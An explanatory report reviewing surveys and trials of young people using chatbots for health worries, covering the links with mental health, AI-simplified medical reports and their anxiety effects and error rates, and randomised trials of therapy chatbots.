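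Many young people ask chatbots about their health despite this distrust, just as people often look up symptoms on websites they don't fully trust. Distrust may protect them from wrong answers, but it may also keep correct answers from helping, since being told that a lump is harmless calms only someone who believes it. A worried teenager who half-believes the answer has a reason to ask again, which is how repeated online searching about health can become a problem in its own right.

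The group also doubted whether chatbots get people to seek help. They said that a chatbot will often guide a user with concerning thoughts about their mental health towards a trusted person or a professional, but that many people don't reach out even when told to. If that is also true of physical health, the number of replies that end with "see your doctor" is a poor measure of how many users go.

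Feeling calmer can also be the wrong outcome. The girl with the knee scan loses nothing by calming down if the lesion is harmless and her doctor is going to look at the report. But a boy with sudden, severe pain in one testicle may have torsion, a twisting that cuts off the blood supply, and he needs surgery within hours. If a chatbot reassures him and he waits until morning, he could lose the testicle and still remember the chat as comforting. A useful survey would therefore have to record what the worry was, how the person felt afterward and what they did next.

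### Links with poor mental health

Several large surveys compare young people who seek support from AI with those who don't, and in all of them the users have worse mental health.

The Jed Foundation surveyed more than 5,500 American middle and high school students between October 2025 and April 2026. It found that students who used AI for emotional support, advice on problems or companionship, or when experiencing difficult emotions, had poorer mental health, were lonelier and were more likely to have a history of suicidal thoughts and behaviours. The charity announced the full results in October 2026 under the headline *New JED Research Shows Link Between Teens' AI Use, Suicidal Thoughts and Behaviors*.

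Kayla Anderson, who led the research, told NPR that it is unclear whether AI use contributes to poor mental health or whether students already in distress are more likely to turn to AI. The headline refers to a "history" of suicidal thoughts, so some of those thoughts may date from before the student first used a chatbot. Nearly three in five of these students have turned to AI when sad, stressed or lonely, so little can be inferred about a particular student's risk from the fact that they have done so.

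The University of Ottawa's *uOttawa study finds AI use for emotional support may signal youth distress* describes a much larger survey of 39,761 students in grades 4 to 12, conducted in four Ontario school boards between May 2025 and March 2026. About 21% had asked a chatbot for help with their feelings or for advice about relationships. By the study's criteria, 57.7% of these students had serious emotional problems, while the figure for the other students was 29.2%.

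Together, the two percentages mean that about 35% of all the students met these broad criteria, far more than would be likely to get a diagnosis. About two-thirds of the students with serious emotional problems had not asked a chatbot for this kind of help, so an adult who relied on chatbot use as a warning sign would miss most of them.

Before any adjustment, serious emotional problems were nearly twice as common among the users as among non-users. After the researchers adjusted for demographics, loneliness, use of AI for schoolwork and "mattering" (the sense of being important to other people), such problems were 26% more common among users. If 29% of non-users have them, that would mean about 37% of otherwise similar users do. Most of the original difference therefore comes from users being lonelier, feeling that they matter less, or differing in the other ways the researchers measured.

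The remaining 26% may come from things nobody measured, such as trouble at home. But if chatbots make students lonelier, the adjustment removes part of the harm from the estimate, and 26% is too low.

The Bath survey shows the same pattern on a smaller scale. More than a third of students with very low wellbeing had used AI for mental health support, compared with a quarter of all respondents.

People's reasons for using AI seem to matter more for their mental health than whether they use it. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* (Nagata, Hur and colleagues, 2026), a review of the research, found the clearest links with poor mental health where people use AI to meet social or emotional needs. In a study of young adults, those who used it for that kind of support had more depression and anxiety, while those who used it for learning and exploration had less of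 both and were less lonely. Among Chinese college students, depression was linked to using chatbots for companionship but not for learning.

This counts against the idea that talking to a chatbot is bad for people whatever the subject, since talking to one about homework would then be harmful too. Emotional conversations may still make people feel worse.

### Which way the cause runs

Chatbots could even be helping the users in all these surveys. In an invented example, teenagers who use a chatbot average 12 on the GAD-7 anxiety scale when they start and 10 a month later, while teenagers who never use one average 6 throughout. A survey at the end of the month would correctly show that the chatbot users are more anxious, with an average of 10 against 6, but not that they had improved. The survey results would be the same if the users had started at 8 and risen to 10.

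Researchers can tell these cases apart by measuring the same people's anxiety and chatbot use twice, say in September and again in March. To test whether use comes before distress, they compare users and non-users who had the same anxiety score in September and see which group is more anxious in March. To test whether distress comes before use, they compare teenagers who used chatbots equally in September and see whether the more anxious ones use them more by March.

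Nagata and colleagues describe one study of this kind in Chinese adolescents. Anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, mainly because the more distressed adolescents used it to escape their feelings and to find social connection. Dependence did not predict worse mental health later. This supports the view that distress leads to use, but the study is about dependence, where people struggle to control their use, so we can't learn much from it about the many young people who ask for advice only now and then. The reviewers call long-term evidence on adolescents "especially limited", and they think distress and AI use may each lead to the other.

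*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year, and its results depended on how researchers measured loneliness. When they used a single question about emotional isolation, greater use of social chatbots predicted greater loneliness. When they used a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict how connected people later felt. Reporting only one of these results would be misleading.

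Anne Maheux, a developmental psychologist at the University of North Carolina, told NPR that children with worse mental health seek out AI for help, and that the AI use "may be exacerbating those mental health challenges instead of helping". She and her colleagues have studied middle schoolers in one American state, including those who use chatbots for companionship. The study had not come out when NPR reported on it at the end of October 2026, and Maheux described the evidence for a two-way link as preliminary. For now, it deserves less weight than the published surveys, even though it addresses a question they leave open.

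Studies that follow people over time don't rule out every other explanation. A girl whose parents are about to separate may start confiding in a chatbot in September, while her anxiety score is still ordinary, and be much more anxious by March. The separation caused both changes, even though her chatbot use came before the rise in anxiety.

A randomised trial can rule that out. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to different ways of using a chatbot, such as by text or by voice, for four weeks. But comparing these groups can't show whether people would be better off without a chatbot, because that requires a group with no chatbot or with some other kind of help.

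Such a trial would be difficult to run with teenagers. Researchers can't forbid distressed teenagers to use ChatGPT, so some of the comparison group would use a chatbot anyway, which would shrink the difference between the groups. Researchers can randomly choose who is offered a particular chatbot, but this measures the effect of the offer. That effect may differ from the effect on a teenager who went looking for help because she had nobody else to ask.

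## Does a plain explanation make frightening medical information less frightening?

AI explanations make medical reports much easier to read, but it is less clear that they make people less afraid. In some studies, anxiety fell after people read a plain version. But in a 2026 experiment, half the participants were given an original report and half a simplified one, and the two groups were equally anxious. Nearly all the evidence comes from adults, many of whom were reading about someone else's scan.

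Patients now often see a report before they have talked to a doctor. Alabed, Anderson and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large language models for simplifying radiology reports* that American law requires health services to release results immediately, and that British patients can read theirs in the NHS App. *Can AI translations of medical test results reduce confusion and anxiety* (2025), an article from the Colorado hospital group UCHealth, describes a survey of more than 8,000 patients in which 96% preferred to get results at once, even before discussing them with a doctor. About 8% said seeing results first made them more worried.

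### The words or the finding

Radiologists write their reports for other doctors, and many have long believed that patients are frightened because they can't follow the language. *Psychological Impact of AI-Simplified Brain MRI Reports* (Alarifi, Luo and colleagues, 2026) says that patients on online forums often blame the jargon too. Liz Salmi, who was diagnosed with a malignant brain tumour at 29, told UCHealth that she was offended when she first saw the word "unremarkable" in an MRI report, and later found out that it means "normal". If the fear comes from the wording, a plain version should calm patients.

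The rival explanation is that people fear the finding itself. Telling someone that a "neoplasm" is a tumour doesn't make it less dangerous, and a person who didn't know the word may have been calmer before learning what it meant. Alarifi and colleagues connect this with uncertainty management theory, which holds that not knowing can sometimes protect people by letting them keep hoping. Readers of a plain version may also learn that they have a lesion but not whether it matters.

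Both explanations could be right, but for different reports. Learning that "unremarkable" means nothing abnormal was found should calm nearly everyone, but hardly anyone would be calmed by learning that "metastatic" means a cancer has spread. So a study that uses a single report can't settle the question. A better study would test several findings of differing severity on readers who were confused by the original wording.

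### Two experiments with other people's scans

Alarifi and colleagues recruited 803 adults through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay. They randomly gave 402 participants the original report of one man's brain MRI and the other 401 a version that ChatGPT produced when asked, "Can you explain this radiology report in simple terms?" Participants then took a seven-question quiz on the version they had read and answered three questions about worry, unease and pain.

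The simplified report raised the average quiz score from 5.61 to 5.78. Average anxiety, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 3.24 with the simplified report and 3.23 with the original. With 400 people in each group, a true difference in anxiety of more than about 0.13 points is unlikely. So simplifying this report in this way did not meaningfully reduce people's anxiety.

This result is weaker evidence against the wording explanation than it looks, because simplifying the text removed little confusion. People who read the original already got 80% of the quiz right. Even if each extra correct answer lowered anxiety by 0.3 points, a strong effect on a five-point scale, the gain of 0.17 correct answers would lower it by only 0.05 points, too little for the trial to detect.

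Alarifi and colleagues go further and argue that understanding makes people more anxious. In their data, people with higher quiz scores reported slightly more anxiety (a correlation of 0.18, which accounts for about 3% of the variation), as did people with higher health literacy (0.28). But they questioned each person only once, so they didn't observe anyone becoming more anxious as their understanding grew. Participants earned only 25 cents each, so some may have skimmed the report. Those people would have done badly on the quiz and had little reason to worry, which could produce the same correlation.

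Some participants seem to have skimmed, since more than 80% had a degree but 73% scored below "adequate" on a reading test for health information. One of the three anxiety questions came from a questionnaire about dwelling on pain, which may not suit people reading about a brain scan they never had.

*Using AI Could Help Patients Understand Radiology Reports*, a July 2026 news report from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a study from the University of California, San Francisco, with a more encouraging result. The researchers asked 1,815 volunteers from an online research panel to read reports of three CT scans for lung cancer and imagine being the patient. For each scan, the volunteers answered questions after reading the original report and again after reading a ChatGPT version that a radiologist had checked. They understood more and were less anxious after the second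 reading.

The three scans differed in severity, which makes the study a better test than one using a single report. One showed no cancer, one showed no cancer but had complicated incidental findings, and one looked suspicious for cancer. *AI Summaries Clarify Lung Screening Results*, a summary in a trade publication, reports that anxiety fell for all three. The fall for the suspicious scan suggests that people feared more than the finding itself, because stating that finding clearly should not otherwise have calmed them.

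The volunteers also became more willing to wait for a scheduled appointment instead of contacting their doctor the same day. This shift was largest for the complicated but cancer-free scan and smaller for the suspicious one, roughly as a doctor would hope. But some people still misjudged what should happen next after the more serious results, and feeling calmer might lead them to miss a follow-up scan.

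### Why the results differ

Many volunteers in the San Francisco study couldn't tell from the original reports what the next step should be, and the summaries helped most with this. In the brain MRI study, by contrast, most people had understood the original fairly well. Both results would make sense if explanations calm people only when they were confused to begin with.

Readers with weaker English or health literacy had the largest drop in anxiety, which fits this account. *Advancing Patient-Centered Radiology Reporting with LLMs*, by Sohn Lab, the group that ran the study, describes plain explanations as a possible way to reduce disparities in access to medical information. But these readers may have been more anxious after the original report, which would have left more room for their anxiety to drop.

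The volunteers in San Francisco may have felt calmer because of the order of reading, since they all read the original first. By the time they rated their anxiety again, the first shock may have worn off, and they could easily guess that the second version was supposed to help. They might have felt calmer even if they had read the original twice. Alarifi and colleagues avoided this problem by giving each person only one version, and they found no calming effect.

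People find AI versions clearer, and reading order doesn't seem to explain why. In *Enhancing Patient Understanding of Perianal Fistula MRI Findings Using ChatGPT*, researchers showed 61 patients an original report and an AI summary in random order, without saying which was which. They rated the summary about 1.2 points higher for comprehensibility when the report was simple and 1.6 points higher when it was complex, and the advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for order. The patients trusted both versions about equally.

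In *Perceived communication quality of a standardized neuroradiology report following AI-based simplification*, Horr, Walther and colleagues (2026) gave 100 adults in a German radiology waiting area either the original or an AI-simplified version of an invented brain report. The report described a probable meningioma, a tumour that is usually benign. Readers of the AI version, who were not told that AI was involved, rated its clarity at 4.00 out of 5, while readers of the original rated it at 2.17. The study did not measure anxiety or test comprehension, so it shows only that people prefer the plainer text.

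Both online experiments asked volunteers to imagine being ill, so that can't explain why their results disagree. But it could make both experiments poor guides to real fear, because a volunteer who reads that "your" lung scan looks suspicious knows the scan isn't theirs.

*Development and Clinical Evaluation of a Large Language Model–Based System* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to answering this question. It followed 100 patients at a heart hospital in Xiamen, China, who had previously been in hospital with a heart attack or chronic heart failure and were having another ultrasound scan of the heart. On a six-question version of the state anxiety scale, which runs from 6 to 24, they averaged 8.4 after the scan, before they saw any report. The average was 20.1 after they saw the standard report and 12.8 after they saw an AI version that a clinician had reviewed, so they were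 still more anxious at the end than before the first report.

Everyone got the standard report first because the researchers thought it would be unethical to withhold it. They acknowledge that the later drop may partly reflect order, expectation or extreme scores drifting back towards normal, and describe it as an upper bound.

The scores also need checking. The published averages and spreads match what would result if 62 patients had all gone from 8 to 19 on reading the standard report and the other 38 had all gone from 9 to 22. A hundred heart patients would normally differ far more. Until someone examines the raw data, the study is weak evidence that plain reports calm real patients.

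### Patients who could ask questions

In most trials with real patients, the patients could ask a chatbot their own questions, usually before an operation or a course of treatment. This is broader than giving them a rewritten report, and the results were better.

*Effect of a ChatGPT-based digital counseling intervention on anxiety and depression* (2025) reports on 160 people with cancer who had not yet had chemotherapy. The researchers randomly assigned half to counselling with ChatGPT and half to the usual education from clinicians, then compared the groups before the second round of chemotherapy, typically a few weeks after the first. Among the 150 patients in the final analysis, the median anxiety score was 6 in the ChatGPT group and 8 in the other, on a questionnaire scored from 0 to 21.

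This is one of the few results that extend beyond the day of the conversation. The comparison group also received real information, but the benefit may have come from being able to ask questions at any time, or from extra attention, rather than from plainer wording. The participants' median age was 64.

*LLM-Based Preoperative Patient Communications Alleviate Anxiety, Physician Workload*, an article in the cancer newspaper The ASCO Post, describes a trial of 268 men in Shanghai who were about to have their prostates removed. Researchers randomly assigned hospital rooms to one of two groups. The 130 men in one group had the standard discussion before surgery, while the 138 men in the other also received personal answers to their questions from an AI system. Afterwards, the median score on the GAD-7 anxiety questionnaire was 3.5 with AI and 6.5 without. Doctors spent an average of about 11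 minutes on the discussion with AI and 19 without.

The direction of this result is believable, but its size is hard to interpret. The GAD-7 covers the previous two weeks, and most of that time had passed before the men received any answers, so many presumably reported how they felt at that moment instead. Men who share a room also talk to each other, so their scores are not fully independent.

Neither trial gave the comparison group the same amount of extra time with a doctor. *Comparison of preoperative education by artificial intelligence versus traditional physicians* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) came closer to doing so. Its participants were 75 adults waiting for urinary stone surgery at a Chinese hospital. All had a standard consultation with a urologist 12 hours before the operation. Then 25 had a half-hour question session with ChatGPT, 25 with Ernie Bot (a chatbot from the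 Chinese company Baidu), and 25 with a urologist.

The researchers measured anxiety before the session, right after it, three hours before surgery and three hours after surgery. Anxiety fell in all three groups right after the session, most with the urologist, less with ChatGPT and least with Ernie Bot. Three hours before surgery, patients who had talked to the urologist or ChatGPT were still less anxious than before the session, while anxiety in the Ernie Bot group had risen again. Patients who used ChatGPT asked about twice as many questions as the others.

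The trial can't show how much of the drop came from the chatbot sessions, because no group had only the standard consultation. It does suggest that some chatbots calm people more than others, and that half an hour with a doctor calms them more than half an hour with either of these two. For a patient who can't get half an hour with a doctor, a comparison with no session at all would be more relevant.

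A pilot trial, *ChatGPT’s role in alleviating anxiety in total knee arthroplasty consent process*, found that patients who used ChatGPT while deciding whether to consent to a knee replacement were less anxious than other patients both before and after surgery. They averaged 10.5 on the hospital anxiety questionnaire before surgery, compared with 12.8 for the others. Five days after surgery, the averages were 8.3 and 10.7.

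These patients wanted more than definitions. In the urinary stone trial, they asked whether they really needed the operation, whether they could still take their blood pressure pills and how long they would need help afterwards. Volunteers who read the lung summaries most often asked for clearer information about next steps and urgency. People may calm down when they learn what will happen to them, and definitions may help only as far as they make this clear. That would explain why simplifying a brain report did not reduce anxiety while question sessions seemed to help. None of these trials tested the idea directly, for instance by comparing a summary that only defined terms with one that also set out the next steps.

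### How often the explanations are wrong

A clear explanation can still be false, and the best-known error figures come from a trial in Munich. Researchers there alternately gave 200 cancer patients either their standard CT report or a version simplified by Meta's Llama 3.3. According to *A Prospective Controlled Trial of Large Language Model-based Simplification* (2025), the simplified reports cut the median reading time from seven minutes to two. Hellmich (2025), writing for the Technical University of Munich, adds that 80% of patients found the simplified version easy to understand, compared with 9% for the original. The trial's listed outcomes did not include anxiety.

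Radiologists found factual errors in 6% of the simplified reports, omissions in 7% and inappropriate additions in 3%. Between 7% and 16% of the reports had at least one of these problems, depending on how much they overlapped. The radiologists judged 4% of the reports to contain a severe factual error and 4% to contain a severe omission. They corrected the reports before patients saw them, so the patients' high ratings apply to the corrected versions.

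Alabed and colleagues pooled studies of simplified radiology reports and found similar figures. Across 13 studies, 7.2% of the reports contained an error. Clinically significant errors appeared in 0.9%, but that estimate comes from only two studies. The Munich figure for severe errors is several times higher, perhaps because follow-up scans of cancer patients are complicated or because the Munich radiologists were stricter.

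Some mistakes came from reading too much into a finding. Among 60 heart reports that Sun and colleagues checked, one contained the false inference that the patient needed a pacemaker. In *Improving patient understanding of oncology imaging* (2026), Ribeiro, Husson and colleagues asked radiologists and patient representatives at the Royal Marsden, a London cancer hospital, to assess AI versions of cancer scan reports. The reviewers flagged 28 incorrect statements and 10 cases of missing information, though some may have been counted more than once because several reviewers saw each report.

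An explanation can also mislead by its emphasis. In a Colorado pilot study that UCHealth describes, specialists thought about 85% of ChatGPT's 30 summaries captured the original well. But ChatGPT called the vertebral artery, which supplies the brain and spine, "a smaller artery in your neck". It also overemphasized mild sinus disease and recommended unnecessary follow-up. Overemphasis matters particularly for anxiety because it can give a healthy person something new to worry about.

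Readers are unlikely to notice any of this. *Evaluating the Quality and Understandability of Radiology Report Summaries Generated by ChatGPT*, the paper on the Colorado pilot, reports that patient volunteers felt confident in their understanding in 26% of responses about the original reports and 98% of responses about the summaries. Specialists thought only 85% of the summaries were good. The pilot had just four volunteers, all aged 55 or over.

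Chatbots seem to make mistakes at least as often when they answer open questions as when they rewrite reports. In the chemotherapy trial, reviewers judged 88.5% of ChatGPT's answers appropriate. Inaccuracies were most common in advice on diet and sexual health, and young people may be especially reluctant to check advice about sexual health with an adult. In the urinary stone trial, reviewers found three errors in the ChatGPT group and none in the others.

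All these rates come from older models. In the studies that Alabed and colleagues pooled, clinicians' accuracy ratings rose from 4.09 out of 5 for GPT-3.5 to 4.77 for its successor, GPT-4. Current models probably make fewer mistakes with the same reports, but they still can't supply facts that the user has left out.

### A teenager alone with a report

Imagine that the full sentence in the 15-year-old girl's knee report reads: "Incidental 15 mm well-defined lesion in the distal femur, likely a non-ossifying fibroma; radiographs advised." A chatbot could explain it like this:

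> While checking your knee injury, the radiologist noticed a 15 mm spot near the knee end of your thigh bone. It looks most like a non-ossifying fibroma, a harmless growth that many children and teenagers have and that usually goes away without treatment. The radiologist wrote "likely" because the scan doesn't confirm this, and recommends an ordinary X-ray to check. You could show the report to a parent and ask your doctor who will arrange the X-ray.

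It could also write this:

> Good news! It's just a harmless spot that lots of teenagers get. It isn't cancer, so you can forget about it.

Both versions are in plain language and would probably calm her that night, but the short one presents something "likely" as certain and leaves out the X-ray. The short version might score better in a survey that asked only whether the text was easy to understand, or on a measure of anxiety taken five minutes later.

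The short version is also probably right about the lesion, so it is hard to notice that it leaves out the recommended X-ray. Most girls who received it would come to no harm, but it would harm the rare girl whose lesion turns out to be something else and who never has the X-ray. Another girl might learn a week later that the radiologist had recommended one, and then distrust the next explanation even if it is accurate.

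The longer version also reassures her, but with information the report supports. Simplified reports often mix the two kinds of reassurance. Hellmich gives an example from Munich, where the original report noted a small amount of fluid around the heart and the AI version added, "This is a common finding". That may well be true and helpful, but it is a judgement about how worried the patient should be, so someone with medical training needs to check it.

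In the lung, heart, Munich and German waiting-room studies, doctors checked the texts before participants read them. A girl alone with her phone has no doctor to catch severe errors like those in the Munich trial, and she would read them as fact. Philipp Prucker, who led that trial, and his colleagues advise patients not to use a chatbot such as ChatGPT in place of a doctor to simplify their reports.

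She may also give the chatbot less information than Sun and colleagues did. They supplied the patient's medical history, current diagnosis, previous scan and new findings. She pasted only "incidental lesion in the distal femur", leaving out the radiologist's opinion that the lesion is probably harmless and the advice to have an X-ray. With only that phrase, a chatbot would have to either guess or list possibilities ranging from a harmless growth to bone cancer, and that list could frighten her more than the full report would.

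Her question also differs from the researchers'. Alarifi and colleagues had ChatGPT explain a report in simple terms, while she asked a yes-or-no question, whether she has cancer. A printed summary always gives the same answer, but she can keep rewording her question until she gets an answer she likes. For some people, this repeated checking keeps the worry going.

None of the 38 studies that Alabed and colleagues reviewed looked at patients who put their own reports into a chatbot by themselves. They also excluded studies that dealt only with conversations with chatbots. The error rates and ratings above therefore describe a different activity from what many young people probably do, and a doctor's review is likely to make the studied activity safer.

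### Children and adolescents

No published trial appears to have measured anxiety in people under 18 after they read an AI explanation of their own medical report. Young adults are also scarce in this research. In the brain MRI study, 33 of the 803 people were under 30.

Research on AI explanations in children's medicine has focused on parents. Hunter, Thammasitboon and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility of a Large Language Model Chatbot to Support Parental Understanding*, let 14 parents of children in intensive care each spend ten minutes questioning a chatbot that had information from their child's medical record. The researchers were testing whether a randomised trial would be practical, so the study provides little evidence about whether the parents became calmer.

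*Evaluation of Five Large Language Models for Parental Education in Pediatric Anesthesia* assessed the reliability and readability of chatbots' answers for parents whose children were about to have an anaesthetic. It notes that the children of very anxious parents tend to be more agitated before surgery and to need more pain relief. Explaining the anaesthetic to parents might therefore help their children too, although anxious children may also make their parents anxious.

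Researchers have tested explanations for children in randomised trials. Tosun Söner, Kızıldağ and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Preoperative Visual Explanation on Anxiety in Children*, tested visual explanations before surgery on the tonsils and adenoids. Amaya, Kalsotra and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Reality Exposure Therapy and Patient Education for Preoperative Anxiety in Pediatrics*, tested virtual-reality education before ear, nose and throat operations, and also studied its effect on the children's guardians. Both trials prepared children for a known event with staff nearby, which is different from a teenager opening an unexpected result at home.

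The finding in adults that applies best to young people is that AI can make a report readable. In the studies that Alabed and colleagues pooled, simplification lowered CT reports from university level to about the level of an 11- to 13-year-old, according to a formula based on word and sentence length. A 15-year-old should be able to read such a text, but it is less certain that she would understand what it means for her, since the formula doesn't measure that.

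The effect on anxiety is much harder to generalize to teenagers, because it is uncertain even in adults. A plain explanation may help teenagers more, because they have seen fewer medical reports and have more confusion to clear up. In the German waiting room, 53% of the adults had dealt with a radiology report before. But teenagers may also benefit less if they have never had a worrying result turn out to be harmless.

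Young people also depend more on others for the next step. An adult who learns that she needs an X-ray can book an appointment the next morning, but a 15-year-old will usually have to tell a parent first. An explanation written for an adult could therefore be accurate but leave out what the 15-year-old most needs to do.

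## Do chatbots reduce anxiety and low mood in trials?

In most trials, people who use a purpose-built support chatbot for a few weeks end up somewhat less depressed than people who get nothing or only something to read. Results for anxiety vary more. When the comparison group also gets something active to do, such as talking to a different program, the chatbot's advantage often disappears. Most participants were adults, and many were university students. One small trial compared using ChatGPT for support with using no chatbot.

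### One exercise, step by step

Most therapy-style chatbots use techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a talking treatment that teaches people to notice and test the thoughts behind their feelings and to change their behaviour. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress* (Feng, Tian and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 31 randomised trials, 21 of which used chatbots with some CBT.

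In one common CBT exercise, the user tests an upsetting thought. Suppose a 19-year-old student texted a close friend yesterday and has had no reply. A chatbot might take him through the exercise like this:

1. It asks what happened and how anxious he feels from 0 to 10. He explains about the text and picks 8.
2. It asks what went through his mind. He types, "She's sick of me."
3. It shows him a list of common thinking errors. He picks "mind reading", which means assuming that you know what someone else thinks.
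4. It asks for evidence on both sides. She hasn't replied, but she often takes a day or two, and on Tuesday she invited him to a concert.
5. It asks for a thought that fits all of this. He writes, "I don't know why she hasn't answered, and she's often slow."
6. He rates his anxiety again, at 5, and decides to talk to her after Thursday's lecture.

The chatbot never tells him that his friend still likes him, which it cannot know. He practises a method he can use next time without a chatbot.

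A scripted program would stick to these steps. A generative one, whose replies come from a language model, can respond to the concert invitation but also stray from the exercise.

### Woebot in 2017

Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile (2017) ran the best-known trial of a scripted chatbot, reported in *Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults*. They recruited 70 people aged 18 to 28 through a university community's social media page. Of these, 34 had access to the chatbot, Woebot, for two weeks, while the other 36 got a link to a government e-book about depression in college students. Woebot asked users about their mood and what was going on in their lives, then taught CBT ideas through short videos and word games. Chats lasted between 90 seconds and ten minutes. On the first day, Woebot described itself as closer to a "choose your own adventure self-help book" than to a person.

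The researchers measured depression with the PHQ-9, a questionnaire on which people rate how often they have had nine symptoms in the past two weeks. Scores range from 0 to 27. At the end of the two-week trial, the Woebot group averaged 11.1 and the e-book group 13.7, an effect size of 0.44. Scores on the GAD-7 anxiety scale did not clearly differ, averaging 17.4 for Woebot and 16.8 for the e-book. Among people who finished the study, anxiety fell in both groups.

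Dropout makes the depression result less certain. In the e-book group, 31% dropped out, compared with 9% of Woebot users, so the researchers had to estimate many more missing scores in the e-book group. Staff of Woebot Labs, the company behind the product, co-wrote the paper.

The anxiety scores look too high. Both groups started with averages above 18 out of 21 on the GAD-7, while the diagnosed patients in the study that introduced the scale averaged 14.4. Each answer may have been scored from 1 to 4 instead of 0 to 3, which would add seven points to everyone's total. That would not affect the comparison between the groups, but it would make the students look much more anxious than they were.

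A tougher test is to compare Woebot with treatment by a person. The review *Digital Conversational Agents for the Mental Health of Treatment-Seeking Youth* describes a trial in which four weeks of Woebot reduced depression about as much as a clinician-led CBT group. But the review gives no effect size for this trial and notes that the trial reported no significance testing, so it is hard to know how much to trust the result.

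### Generative chatbots against a waiting list

Researchers at Dartmouth College developed Therabot, a generative chatbot for treating depression, anxiety and eating disorders. Heinz and colleagues (2025) tested it on 210 American adults with marked symptoms of depression or anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. About half used Therabot for four weeks while the rest went on a waiting list. Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) reports that symptoms of all three conditions fell more with Therabot. The effect sizes were about 0.8 to 0.9 for depression and 0.8 for anxiety, roughly twice those in most chatbot trials.

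By the eighth week, depression scores had fallen by about 8 points among Therabot users and about 4 points among people on the waiting list. So roughly half of the users' improvement would probably have happened without Therabot.

Nicholas Jacobson, the study's senior author, goes further in Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), calling the results comparable to those of "gold-standard cognitive therapy with outpatient providers". He also says people used Therabot for an average of six hours, which he equates to about eight therapy sessions. The trial had no group that saw a therapist, so his comparison relies on studies of other patients. Staff also supervised the Therabot conversations and could step in if someone seemed to be in danger or the chatbot responded badly.

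A larger trial involved people closer in age to those in the surveys. In *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators*, Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues (2026) studied 977 distressed Israeli university students aged 18 to 32, with an average age of 23. They randomly assigned 324 to weekly in-person group therapy, 324 to a waiting list and 329 to Kai, a generative chatbot that combines CBT with several other approaches. The programme lasted 12 weeks, and the researchers questioned the students again three months later.

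At 12 weeks, Kai users had done about 2.1 points better on the GAD-7 than the waiting list, an effect size of roughly 0.4. But their average score had fallen by only 0.9 points, from 7.2 to 6.3, while the waiting list's had risen by 1.2, from 7.5 to 8.7. Kai seems to have kept students from becoming more anxious at least as much as it relieved existing anxiety.

Kai also beat group therapy on anxiety by 2.1 points, but this is a weak comparison because group therapy didn't work for anxiety, which rose as much in that group as on the waiting list. Even so, 91% of the students in group therapy said the sessions were helpful, which is another reason to be careful with such ratings. Group therapy did help with depression, and on that measure Kai's lead was only 0.65 points, which was not statistically significant.

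Three months after the programme, Kai users were still about 2 points less anxious than the waiting-list group, after adjustment for their starting scores. Only 629 of the 977 students (64%) were still answering by then, so the result could be misleading if those who left differed between the groups.

Kai also had human backup. Software flagged messages that suggested acute distress, and licensed clinicians reviewed them. EurekAlert!, a site for research press releases, describes a human support team that was available around the clock. Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults* reports that the investigators think such a chatbot is probably best used alongside other care or as an early intervention.

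The companion in the Chinese video app Douyin had smaller effects in its trial, one of the five youth studies that Høgsdal and colleagues reviewed. The trial included 657 young adults with at least mild symptoms and an average age of 20.6. Compared with a waiting list, the companion made no difference to anxiety after two weeks but reduced it slightly after four. It reduced depression slightly after two weeks and by even less after four. It may have helped less than Kai because it offers empathy and avoids dwelling on the past but doesn't teach therapy exercises. However, the two trials also differed in country, length and participants.

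### ChatGPT against a therapy app

*Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial that comes closest to testing what many young people do. The trial analysed 147 adults in three groups. One group used ChatMind, an app that has users describe a problem and find a small step towards solving it. Another used ordinary ChatGPT and was told to talk to it about whatever was bothering them, as if it were a therapy chatbot. Both groups were supposed to have three conversations a week for three weeks. The third group only filled in the questionnaires.

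Depression scores fell 2.7 points more with ChatMind and 2.5 points more with ChatGPT than in the group without a chatbot. The effect sizes were 0.47 and 0.44, about the same as Woebot's. For anxiety they were 0.37 and 0.27, and neither was statistically significant. Kuta and colleagues note that the falls in depression scores were smaller than the roughly 3.3-point drop patients typically notice.

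The therapy app, ChatMind, did not clearly outperform ChatGPT on any measure, but this doesn't show that the two work equally well. For depression, the data are consistent with anything from a moderate advantage for ChatMind (0.46) to a moderate advantage for ChatGPT (0.39). The comparison between ChatGPT and no chatbot needs repeating because it was exploratory, meaning the researchers had not committed to it in advance.

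Many people dropped out. According to the paper's text, 92 of the 147 participants answered the final survey, but one of its tables lists 76 dropouts, which would leave 71. Only 39% of the ChatMind group finished all nine sessions, compared with 62% of the ChatGPT group. Getting into ChatMind took extra steps, including entering a promo code, and some people may have found its fixed format tiresome.

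An older trial compared XiaoE, a CBT chatbot for Chinese college students aged 17 to 21, with an e-book and a general chatbot. But the trial predates ChatGPT, so its general chatbot was a different kind of program.

### What happens when researchers pool the trials

Four sets of pooled results agree fairly well on depression but poorly on anxiety. Feng and colleagues covered "adolescents and young adults", defined as ages 15 to 39. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion*, covered only university students and searched for trials up to August 2026. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression*, from November 2026, covered only CBT chatbots. *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions* summarises earlier reviews, including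 one that covered 18 trials in which participants' average ages ranged from about 19 to 40.

In this table, a positive effect size means that the chatbot group had fewer symptoms than the comparison group.

| Source | Comparison | Depression | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Various, no other chatbots | 0.43 (17 trials) | 0.37 (18 trials) |
| Shao and colleagues | Waiting list or low-intensity material | 0.41 (3 trials) | 0.44 (4 trials) |
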